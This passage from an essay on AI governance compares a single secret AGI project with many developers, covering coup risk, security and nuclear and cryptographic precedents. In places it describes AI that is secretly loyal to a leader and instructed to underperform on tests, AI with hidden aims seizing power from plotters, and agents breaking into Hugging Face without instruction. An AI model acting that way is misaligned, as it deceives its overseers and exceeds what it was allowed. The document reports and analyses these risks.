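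Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that no "single company working in secret" will solve AI safety. His company's business depends on open AI, so he has an interest in this view. The Medicare case offers weaker support for his view, since the public could use the website all summer without noticing anything wrong.

### Checks inside a secret project

Supporters of a single project can reply that it need not lack critics. A government can give reviewers security clearance, pay some of its staff to argue against the others, and allow plenty of time for this work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes what this might involve if the US government took direct control of AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should.

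In her plan, technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability listed as dangerous. An emergency channel carries warnings to the President. She bases this channel on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Even a junior employee can halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. Longer halts need approval from more senior people.

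Employees who disagree with a safety decision can take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and they can do so anonymously through a representative. The project also needs permission from a board of civilian experts before it trains a larger model, uses one internally or gives it new powers. The technical staff must make a safety case for each request, and the most serious decisions need more than a simple majority. One team audits the project's precautions, and another works only on estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

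Some of these measures need much more from outsiders than others:

| Measure | Who would do it | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and emergency warnings | Technical staff | Very little |
| Halting a training run | Any technical employee at first, then the board | Very little, once there is a board |
| Hearing dissent | A panel, perhaps of internal auditors | Laws that protect employees |
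| Approving each stage | The board | A law giving it authority, and independent experts to sit on it |
| Audit | Possibly a special inspector general | Legal powers and specialist auditors |
| Checking compliance with treaties | A national laboratory | Chip makers and foreign partners |

A project could run the first two in complete secrecy, and they would probably catch many ordinary errors. But both still rely on somebody recognising the danger. OpenAI's on-call staff received the alert of 27 June and decided they didn't need to stop the test. They would not have had that choice under a fixed rule that any unauthorised use of the internet ends a test.

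The board and the auditors matter most because reviewers whose careers don't depend on the project are needed to find the errors its staff are attached to. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its authority, because a board that can only advise is easy to ignore. The Manhattan Project had a panel of four physicists whose recommendations weren't binding, and many of the project's scientists disagreed with the panel when it supported using the bomb against Japan. But Congress can't give power to a board for a project it doesn't know about, so a project with these checks couldn't hide from Congress, as the Manhattan Project tried to, though it could still hide its work from the public and from rivals.

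Finding independent experts could also be difficult. She suggests recruiting them from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, partly because the project may already have hired most of the people who worked at AI companies. Those organisations gained much of their experience by studying the companies' models. If all frontier work moved into one secret project, training new experts to replace them would be hard.

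The single project's clearest advantage is time, because it can set one rule for when to stop without fearing that a less careful American company will ignore the rule and overtake it. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a limit on how much AI may speed up the research, since work that goes 30 times as fast could need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. Fear of China could still make the project hurry, so she would have a separate office track Chinese progress. Its staff would have no reason to exaggerate that progress to justify going faster.

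She accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. If it did, she would want the United States to tell China, and ideally to share evidence of the dangerous abilities that caused the pause.

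## Abuse of power by one holder against misuse by many

Even good reviewers may not help if a secret project's leaders want power and its AI works as they intend. The danger is greatest when only one group has the most capable AI, because nobody else can resist it. Wider access makes such abuse harder, but it may also give the AI to a terrorist or a reckless company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither arrangement is automatically safe. It also points out that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power would do harm and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail.

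### How a small group could take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give such an explanation in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. AI was far less capable than this when they wrote.

Today, anyone who wants to seize a country needs many soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and some of them will refuse. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Employees can also restrain a company. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) reports that in 2018 about 4,000 people at Google petitioned against the use of its technology for autonomous warfare, and managers gave up a military contract.

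Leaders could remove this obstacle by replacing these people with AI loyal only to the leaders themselves. In one scenario described by Davidson and colleagues, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival country is threatening war. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which the robots should follow when the two conflict. The head of state might then use AI advisers to find a legal loophole that human soldiers would never take seriously but the robots would accept.

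The plotters would not need to control the whole army. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey in 1967. Small forces can succeed if other soldiers stay out of the way, perhaps because they fear bloodshed or realise too late what is happening.

An AI could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve its users while working for somebody else. A chief executive might first replace the company's engineers with AI that follows his instructions, then tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors. Years later, the army might buy weapons controlled by one of these systems. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 this took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover.

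Even if the army never used AI weapons, a few people might have sole access to AI much better than everyone else's. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to do about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If an AI worker needed as much computing power as a brain, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) of them. Whoever commanded these workers could have them plan an election campaign, break into military computers or design weapons for robots to build in secret.

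A short lead might be enough to give one developer a large advantage over its rivals. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years do now. In that case, a rival four months behind would be like a developer with GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, competing against one with ChatGPT. The best open-weights models already trail the best closed ones by about four months, but that gap matters far less at today's pace of progress.

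It is not certain that so few people will have the best AI. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held first place on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and the cost of staying at the front was growing about 2.5 times a year. But more than twenty groups have trained models near the top of the cost range since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. Davidson and colleagues think the pressures towards fewer developers are stronger, but they count the growing number of groups as evidence against their view.

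The report makes no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. Plotters who did seize it might also fail to keep it, because an AI with hidden aims of its own could help with the coup and then take over from them. A reader of the report thought a coup would make this more likely, because the plotters would have to trust the AI when they had few people left to check it.

Governments can also abuse AI that is much less advanced. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares systems that help governments control people under different political regimes. It finds the same features in democracies and autocracies, including centralised collections of personal data and gaps in oversight. These features do not depend on the AI being advanced or even accurate, so preventing any developer from getting far ahead would do little to prevent this kind of abuse.

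### What secrecy makes easier

Secrecy most helps leaders keep exclusive access to AI abilities, because other people cannot demand a share of an ability they don't know about. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, companies did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do. Leaders with a secretly loyal model could also instruct it to do badly on tests, so that even its testers would underestimate it.

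Secrecy about training makes secret loyalties harder to find. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, but the team that could only ask the model questions did not. Auditors can look inside a model if its developer releases the weights, but they still lack some of the best evidence if the training data stays private.

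Making AI openly loyal to a leader depends least on secrecy. In another scenario, a popular president announces that AI throughout the government will give priority to his instructions. The press objects and officials resign, but he goes ahead and the courts allow it. The public knows about the change but fails to stop it. Secrecy would matter more inside a company, because outsiders might not know that AI loyal to the chief executive had replaced the engineers.

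The number of developers matters separately from how secretive they are. If several have equally good AI, each can check the others' systems for secret loyalties, and an army can buy from more than one so that no supplier controls all its weapons. Several secretive companies could still provide this protection, but a single project would not, even if it published its research, because nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its latest systems.

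### Whether the West should have a single project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these dangers against the benefits of merging all Western AGI development into one project. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published it as a rough note for discussion before its report on coups.

A single project would have no Western competitor to make it hurry, though teams inside it might still race one another. Regulation could also slow competing companies. Competition sometimes improves safety, which Forethought calls a race to the top. Companies may look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, or make safer products if customers can tell the difference. Such competition may be one reason Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models after the Hugging Face attack in 2026,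 though they may also have feared that somebody else would disclose the break-ins first.

Merging American projects into one could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling chips might lengthen it, giving the country more time to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan, where the chips come from. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause when it mattered most, even with a comfortable lead.

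Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project would also have less reason to sell its best AI, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would probably also be closer to the government, since a president can deal closely with only a few organisations. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell them, or ban the project from political lobbying. But the project wouldn't need these rules to survive, as a company needs its customers, so its leaders could abandon them more easily.

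A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would attract stronger attacks, perhaps before it was ready. It might also grow so large that it had more staff and buildings to guard than all the separate companies combined. Forethought expects a single project to be better at keeping AI from less skilled thieves than from China, which would have the skill to attack it and an even stronger reason to try.

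Forethought is very unsure whether a single project would be better or worse overall, but its best guess is worse, because power would be concentrated. It thinks how well a project is run matters more than the number of projects. It also doesn't think a single project is inevitable. Large training runs favour fewer developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make money.

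Readers raised several objections to the note:

- Concentrated human power is a danger only if humans keep control of the AI. The authors put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and one reader thought the whole argument depended on this. Forethought had accepted that a high enough risk could reverse its conclusion.
- Thieves need to succeed only once. Suppose they have a 50% chance of robbing a single project. If there are three projects and the thieves divide their effort, they might have a 33% chance against each, but their chance of robbing at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%.
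- A merged project might reach dangerous abilities sooner. One reader therefore wanted to compare the arrangements when their AI was equally capable, instead of on the same date.
- The government might choose a bad leader. Another reader had begun a similar article but stopped, expecting the American government of the time to appoint somebody who did not care about the dangers.

Another reader thought that merging the projects would greatly slow AI progress, and compared it with research on nuclear fusion. The reader said that supporters of one reactor design won most of the government money for half a century, so other designs got little attention. Someone replied that fusion had probably needed better magnets and electronics all along. If the first reader is right about AI, losing competing ideas might improve safety, unless the neglected ideas were about how to make AI safe.

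### Why wide access is hard to take back

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can't delete other people's copies, and those people can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A published method is just as hard to take back. Even Clifton and colleagues, who work on and support decentralised AI, accept that sharing increases the danger of leaks. If an organisation discovers a possible route to AGI and has to explain it to every member before they vote on it, any member could pass it to somebody dangerous.

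Keeping a model private may only delay its misuse. Algorithms are becoming about three times as efficient each year, so a model that cost $900 million to train would cost about $100 million two years later, even if computing power got no cheaper. Davidson and colleagues note that less wealthy groups can often reproduce an ability one or two years after the leaders. Whether the delay helps depends on how defenders use it.

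Attackers and defenders both look for weaknesses in software. An attacker can use one immediately, but a defender has to write a fix and get people to install it. Giving defenders the best AI early could make up for this disadvantage. Anthropic's Glasswing programme gave defenders this early access, and disclosures then jumped. The jump shows that defenders found more weaknesses, but not that they fixed them before attackers could exploit them.

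The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence of how AI could help attackers. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break in, so the incident is better evidence of what the AI could do by itself than of what a human criminal could do with its help. A criminal would have a deliberate plan, but would usually have much less computing power and have to get past the safeguards on a public model. Hugging Face also discovered the attack itself, so its defences were of some use.

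Defending against disease is slower than defending against software attacks. A software company can send a correction to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected. A small amount of AI help to attackers could therefore matter more in biology, but that help is difficult to measure. Researchers can give one group of beginners an AI and another only a search engine, then compare how many in each group complete a laboratory task. If the groups do equally well, that is good evidence that the AI doesn't help beginners much, but weaker evidence about trained biologists or later models.

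A trial can also miss a small benefit from AI that would be serious in the real world. Suppose ten people want to release a dangerous microbe, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If AI raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 40%. But in a trial with 50 people in each group, those rates would produce an average of 0.5 successes without AI and 2.5 with it, a difference that could easily be luck.

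### Sharing an ability with several people

Between one holder and everyone there is a lot of room. If a single executive has an AI that can plan a coup, giving the same AI to an auditor, a regulator and members of rival political parties greatly reduces the danger of abuse. It adds only a few people who might leak or misuse it. Davidson and colleagues suggest different groups for different abilities:

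| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking | People who protect critical systems at first, then a wider group |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Political and business strategy | Usually everyone |

One recommendation is never to let one person have sole access. If nobody is supposed to have an ability, the restrictions must be impossible to get around, or the one person who gets around them will have it alone.

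The suggestions work best when the abilities come separately. A general AI that is good at strategy may also be good at hacking, so a developer would have to release one while reliably blocking the other. With open weights, users could remove the block.

### One bad apple or one good apple

The people who should have access to a finished AI may differ from those who should build one. In the discussion of Forethought's note, a critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe and others are disastrous. Each additional project draws another ball, which raises the chance of at least one disaster even if the projects do not race.

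If each of n developers independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Developers | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |

The developers' risks may not be independent. If they all use the same training method, it may fail for all of them or for none, in which case the chance that at least one of the five fails is 5% instead of 23%. If shared and independent outcomes are equally likely, the chance is about 14%, halfway between the two.

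However, correlation makes it more likely that all developers fail at once. If five independent developers each have a 5% chance of failure, it is almost impossible for all five to fail, so somebody with a safe AI will nearly always be left to help. If they all succeed or fail together, there is a 5% chance that nobody will be. A fault at one large developer could also affect many businesses at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites figures showing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88% of the requests that businesses' software sent to language models.

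Effective defence also lowers the combined risk. If the other developers can stop four out of five disasters before they become serious, each developer's 5% risk falls to 1%. The combined risk for five developers is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, about the same as the 5% risk from a single project with nobody to stop it.

The critic doubted that defence would work so well, because humans die easily and can be threatened through their families, and a misaligned AI has neither weakness. The critic also thought that a three-month lead for a safe AI over a misaligned one would help very little. The defences that might work, such as controlling who can use powerful computers, seemed to the critic much like a single project. One of the note's authors disagreed with this comparison, because a regulator that approves training runs does not own the resulting AI.

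The author also argued that one careful company might make the whole industry safer. It could find and share a way to align AI, or prove by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. It could also show that safe development is commercially possible, which would leave other companies no excuse for being careless. Having more projects raises the chance that at least one does this.

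Suppose each of five developers independently has a 40% chance of making its AI safe:

| Arrangement | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| A single project | 40% |
| Five developers, and one safe AI saves everyone | 92% |
| Five developers, and one unsafe AI ruins everything | 1% |

The figures are 1 − 0.6⁵ (about 92%) for the good apple and 0.4⁵ (about 1%) for the bad one. The same developers therefore produce very different results depending on whether success or failure spreads more easily.

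A developer with a safer method can save the others if the method is easy to copy and they adopt it before anyone's unsafe AI is powerful enough to do permanent harm. It might also use its own AI to defend everyone. But a single developer can ruin the outcome by ignoring the safer method, perhaps because it makes the product slower, if that developer's AI can do damage faster than others can respond.

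The critic thought that sharing a solution to alignment would probably help a lot, but did not expect companies to give something so valuable to competitors. The critic put the chance of making a real difference at 30% for experimental evidence of power-seeking and 20% for better safety practices. The author expected one good actor to matter more than one bad actor for the next few years, but accepted that the bad actor might matter more once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

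The author and the critic returned to the question after OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025. The critic said that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the critic, had switched to them because they were more capable. OpenAI had also withdrawn a version of another model that flattered its users too much, so customers had some influence. But people notice flattery in everyday use, and they might never notice an AI that behaved well until it had a chance to seize power. The author agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

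The 5% example also allows a rough comparison between a disaster with many developers and an abuse of power by one. Suppose a single project has a 5% risk of disaster, and that if it avoids disaster its leaders may seize power. Suppose also that nobody can seize power when there are five developers, and that a seizure of power would be as bad as a disaster. The single project is the worse choice if the chance of a seizure is above the figure in the last column:

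| Five developers | Their chance of disaster | Break-even chance of a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 5% risk | 23% | 19% |
| Racing raises each one's risk to 8% | 34% | 31% |
| Each has a 5% risk, but the others stop four disasters out of five | 4.9% | 0% |

In the top row, the single project has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster. If its leaders then have a 19% chance of seizing power, the chance of a good outcome is 0.95 × 0.81, or 77%, the same as with five developers. For someone who thinks a dictatorship is only half as bad as a disaster, the break-even chance of a seizure of power is about 37%.

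## Whether a secret lead can be kept

A single Western project would still have rivals abroad, and it would stay ahead of them only as long as they could not copy its work. In a June 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed over whether the first developers to set off an intelligence explosion would quickly control far more of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry did. Hanson thought they would not, because one team was unlikely to find an idea powerful enough to take it from nothing to world domination in a few weeks.

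In the online discussion *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a commenter objected that governments have far more research resources and keep secrets better, as nuclear weapons had shown. By the commenter's account, Hanson considered the Manhattan Project a wartime anomaly and said that attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers had not worked for long. The commenter answered that secrecy had been much less worthwhile in those cases than it would be for human-level AI. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the commenter thought four years would be "a long, long time" for AI that could improve itself. The commenter admitted that software is easier to steal, but did not think this changed the conclusion.

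Another commenter claimed that the NSA kept secrets so well that most people had no idea what it had built. If the agency developed a superintelligence, the commenter expected it to stay secret and "chained up in their basement".

### Who knew about the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project was too large to be invisible. At its peak in June 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, or one in every 500 working Americans, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). About half a million people worked on it at some point. Anyone living nearby could see the factories, but very few people knew what they were for, and most of the workers didn't know either.

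Congress did not know either. Vannevar Bush, the scientist who oversaw the early work, told President Roosevelt that defending the budget before a committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The first money therefore came from funds that Roosevelt could spend as he liked, according to an article published by the Federation of American Scientists. When members of Congress tried to find out what was using so many resources, officials sent them away.

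The Soviet Union was much better informed. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, which set out everything British scientists had learned about making a bomb. The head of the American programme had also received the report, but filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Ord thinks the Soviet Union may have had the summary slightly before the American scientists saw the report.

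| Who | When they learned of the work on a bomb |
|---|---|
| Soviet intelligence | September 1941 (British work), early 1942 (American work) |
| A few leaders of Congress | 1944 |
| Harry Truman, vice president until that month | April 1945 |
| The American public and most of Congress | August 1945 |

The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on the historian Alex Wellerstein to explain how this happened. The project's security staff wanted to stop enemy spies, stop allied spies, and keep politicians, the public and even the project's own scientists from knowing the full extent of the work. They failed only to stop the allied spies. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was particularly worried that Congress would cut off his funding or investigate him after the war, and this may have drawn effort away from catching spies. The FBI and army intelligence shared that job and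 disliked each other. The project also needed the best physicists it could find, and many of them sympathised with the Soviet Union.

Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for Moscow, but together they passed on about 10,000 pages. By March 1943 the Soviet Union had learned that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium, which was much easier to purify for a bomb than uranium-235. In 1945 spies supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Two of them sent it separately, which reassured Soviet leaders that it was not an American trick. Most of the spies acted out of conviction. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, offered to help because he did not want the United States to be able to blackmail the Soviet Union.

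American intelligence later identified Hall from decoded Soviet messages. It let him go because prosecuting him would have revealed that it could read the messages. The public did not learn what he had done until 1995.

### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. Truman had received plenty of predictions about when this would happen, and nearly all of them were wrong, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Historians still disagree about how much later the test would have been without spying:

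| Estimate | Time saved | American lead without spying |
|---|---|---|
| The range that Ord gives as a common estimate | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 6 years |
| David Holloway, historian of the Soviet programme | 2 to 3 years | 6 to 7 years |
| Michael Gordin, historian of science | Possibly none | Possibly 4 years |

Gordin's reason is that Soviet scientists spent so long checking and adapting what the spies sent that they might have worked it out themselves in the same time. He accepts that the material saved them a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* agrees more with Holloway, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. It adds that certainty about the bomb could matter even if spying did not make it arrive sooner. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons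 would keep the Americans out.

Theft explains only part of the Soviet success. Holloway stresses that the Soviet Union already had strong physicists and competent engineers, who could use what they received. A country without them would have gained much less from the same 10,000 pages.

Rivals could learn some of the most useful information without stealing it. In the early years, nobody knew whether an atomic bomb would take years or decades, or how much it would cost, and a government that tried and failed would lose everything it had spent. Ord therefore counts the fact that a bomb was possible among the most important secrets. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after learning in 1942 that others were working on a bomb, and again after Hiroshima. The Americans could not use the bomb without revealing that it was possible. An AI developer also reveals what is possible if it demonstrates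 a new ability, but it can avoid this by using the ability only inside the company.

Secrecy can also attract attention. Soviet scientists realised that the United States must be working on a bomb when the names of leading physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals.

Within three days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. General Groves, who ran the project, knew that thousands of scientists were about to go home and that he could not stop them from talking. By publishing some facts, he made clear which ones were still secret, and could prosecute anyone who revealed them. The report explained how to separate uranium and make plutonium but left out the design of the plutonium bomb.

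Ord thinks this told the Soviet Union little that its spies had not already reported, while Gordin thinks it was a valuable guide for the thousands of engineers who joined the Soviet project. Both could be right, since Soviet leaders could presumably give a published book to far more people than they could trust with stolen documents. The first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut a reactor down. Groves's staff had meant to leave the problem out, so they removed the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and inferred that the missing sentence was important.

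### Secrets of the codebreakers

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to find a safe way to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key for opening them. Neither Ellis nor his colleagues could find a mathematical procedure that would do this.

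In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. His method works because it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but extremely hard to find the primes from their product. The following year Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anybody could tap.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this, published the general idea and a version of Williamson's method in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a version of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ did not admit that its staff had been first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the published methods protected much of the world's online commerce. GCHQ seems to have made little use of its lead, so keeping the discoveries secret did not give it power.

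The NSA and the computer company IBM kept a different secret for longer. In the mid-1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the American government adopted in 1977. By 1974 its designers had built it to resist an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the coded versions differ, which can gradually reveal the key. The designers agreed with the NSA to keep the attack secret because it would work on many other ciphers.

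Some outsiders suspected that the NSA had secretly weakened DES. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that the design team had already known of the attack and had built DES to resist it. The cipher had been public since 1975, so anyone who knew what to look for could have inferred this from its design, but it took outsiders about fifteen years.

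Attempts to control knowledge that was already public went much worse. In 1978 the American government put secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications for encryption devices, then withdrew both within months after protests. It also restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, so companies often sold foreign customers weaker versions with 40-bit keys. By 1995 hobbyists with ordinary office computers could try all of the about one trillion possible keys in days. By then people around the world were using PGP, a strong encryption program that an American programmer had released in 1991. The government dropped most of the export restrictions in 2000.

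### How long the leads lasted

| Secret | Found or tested | Others caught up | Lead | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years | Spying and Soviet research |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 or 1955 | 1 or 3 years | Mostly Soviet research |
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | Independent discovery |
| Cocks's method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | Independent discovery |
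| Williamson's method | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years | Independent discovery |

The table gives two dates for the hydrogen bomb because the Soviet test of 1953 used fusion but got most of its power from fission. It leaves out any secret that somebody is still keeping, so the true average may be longer.

Hanson was right about restrictions on a technology that outsiders already understand and want. Supporters of the NSA theory can cite differential cryptanalysis, which outsiders did not know to look for. But a few people can keep a mathematical idea secret because they need little equipment to work on it, while a superintelligence would need a great many chips, which are harder to hide. The NSA is also worse at keeping secrets than the 2011 commenter believed, since Edward Snowden, one of its contractors,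 gave journalists thousands of its documents in 2013.

How long a secret lasts also depends on how many people are working on the same problem. Very few researchers outside governments studied codes in 1970. By contrast, once Otto Hahn's discovery of fission became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw within about a week of one another that it might allow a chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard had kept that idea secret since 1933. He persuaded Fermi to stay quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published, and by the end of April Germany had a secret nuclear project. AI today is closer to physics in 1939. Thousands of researchers are working on similar problems, so others will probably soon rediscover most good ideas.

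Publication does not always help a rival, though. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor, so they had to depend on scarce heavy water. Soviet scientists had published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, but the Germans apparently never noticed it.

Ord expects that the key ideas behind each AI breakthrough would leak within two months to two years, even if the developer's security were as strict as at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. He concludes that researchers cannot leave safety work until just before the end of development, because the leading developer would have almost no time left for it.

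How much a delay is worth depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose rivals learn everything the leader does after a delay of T months and can use it at once. If m is again the leader's research speed-up, its lead settles at m × T:

| Delay before rivals learn | Ordinary speed (m = 1) | Twice as fast (m = 2) | Nine times as fast (m = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 1.5 years |
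| 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 18 years |
| 4 years | 4 years | 8 years | 36 years |

The last column uses the pace Davidson thinks possible, three years of progress in four months. At that pace, even a project that leaks after two months keeps a large lead. The 2011 commenter's reply to Hanson therefore holds if AI research speeds up a great deal, but is much weaker if it does not.

### What an AI developer has to hide

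| What | Form it takes | How outsiders could learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A file of perhaps a terabyte | Theft |
| Methods | Code, documents and conversation | Staff who leave, spies, independent discovery |
| Staff | Hundreds of specialists | Changes in who publishes and who works where |
| Chips | Hundreds of thousands of processors | Manufacturers, suppliers and export records |
| Power | About a gigawatt at the largest sites | Satellite pictures, permits and grid connections |

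The weights are the easiest to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection of one gigabit per second could copy it out of the building in a little over two hours. If the developer limited all traffic leaving the computers that store the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than nine days, giving security staff more time to notice it.

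Someone who steals an AI model's weights gets the finished product of all the computing power that went into training it. No atomic spy could steal anything comparable. The physicist Alan Nunn May gave the Soviet Union 162 micrograms of uranium-235, and the Hiroshima bomb contained more than 300 million times as much. Spies could copy the bomb's design, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own factories to make the material.

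Even so, a thief needs chips to run the model. If the developer has 500,000 chips and the thief has 50,000, the thief can run only a tenth as many artificial researchers, so the developer will still do research faster. The theft removes the developer's lead in model quality, but the developer begins to build a new one.

Methods that need fewer chips can weaken that advantage in chips. After the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore and hoped this would slow other countries down. The Soviet Union had only poor ore, which made separating enough uranium-235 slow and expensive. But poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, and Soviet spies had told their government about that route. Similarly, a country that cannot buy enough chips would gain most from stealing a method that needs fewer of them.

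How much a thief can learn from documents depends on why the leader is ahead. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying on ideas matters less if progress comes mainly from larger models and more computing power. It also points out that good researchers have a sense of which experiments are worth trying, but would struggle to write it down. A rival might have to hire those researchers to get it.

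Chips and power are much harder to hide. A one-gigawatt site uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and holds half a million chips if each uses two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of such sites from satellite pictures and building permits, partly by looking at the cooling equipment. A government could classify the permits, but it could not easily hide the buildings, the power lines or the heat from another country's satellites.

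But seeing a site does not reveal its purpose. This was true of the Manhattan Project's factories, and an AI project would be even easier to disguise among the many data centres that serve ordinary customers. A rival government can count the sites and then send spies to find out what the computers are doing, while the public can only count the sites.

The comparison with the bomb also fails in one important way, because an AI company, unlike a bomb project, has customers. Every time it releases a model, it shows its rivals what is possible. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who see nothing in the nuclear world like the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

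### Copying, theft and a hidden microphone

The cheapest way to copy a model is distillation, in which a rival collects a very large number of the model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants strict limits on chip sales to China, so it stands to benefit from the accusation.

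A rival can distill a model only if it can use that model. A developer that keeps its best system inside the company prevents distillation, and a rival has to steal the weights or recruit an insider instead. In this respect, complete secrecy protects a lead better than the partial secrecy of today's companies.

An insider may take files. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that the indictment accuses him of uploading more than 500 confidential files over about a year, including some that described the data centres Google uses to train AI. He allegedly avoided detection by pasting the text into a note-taking application and converting it to PDFs.

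In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in one of the company's executive conference rooms. Staff found the thumb-sized device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to the FBI complaint described in CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. It had been there for about two days. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no security camera at the time. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

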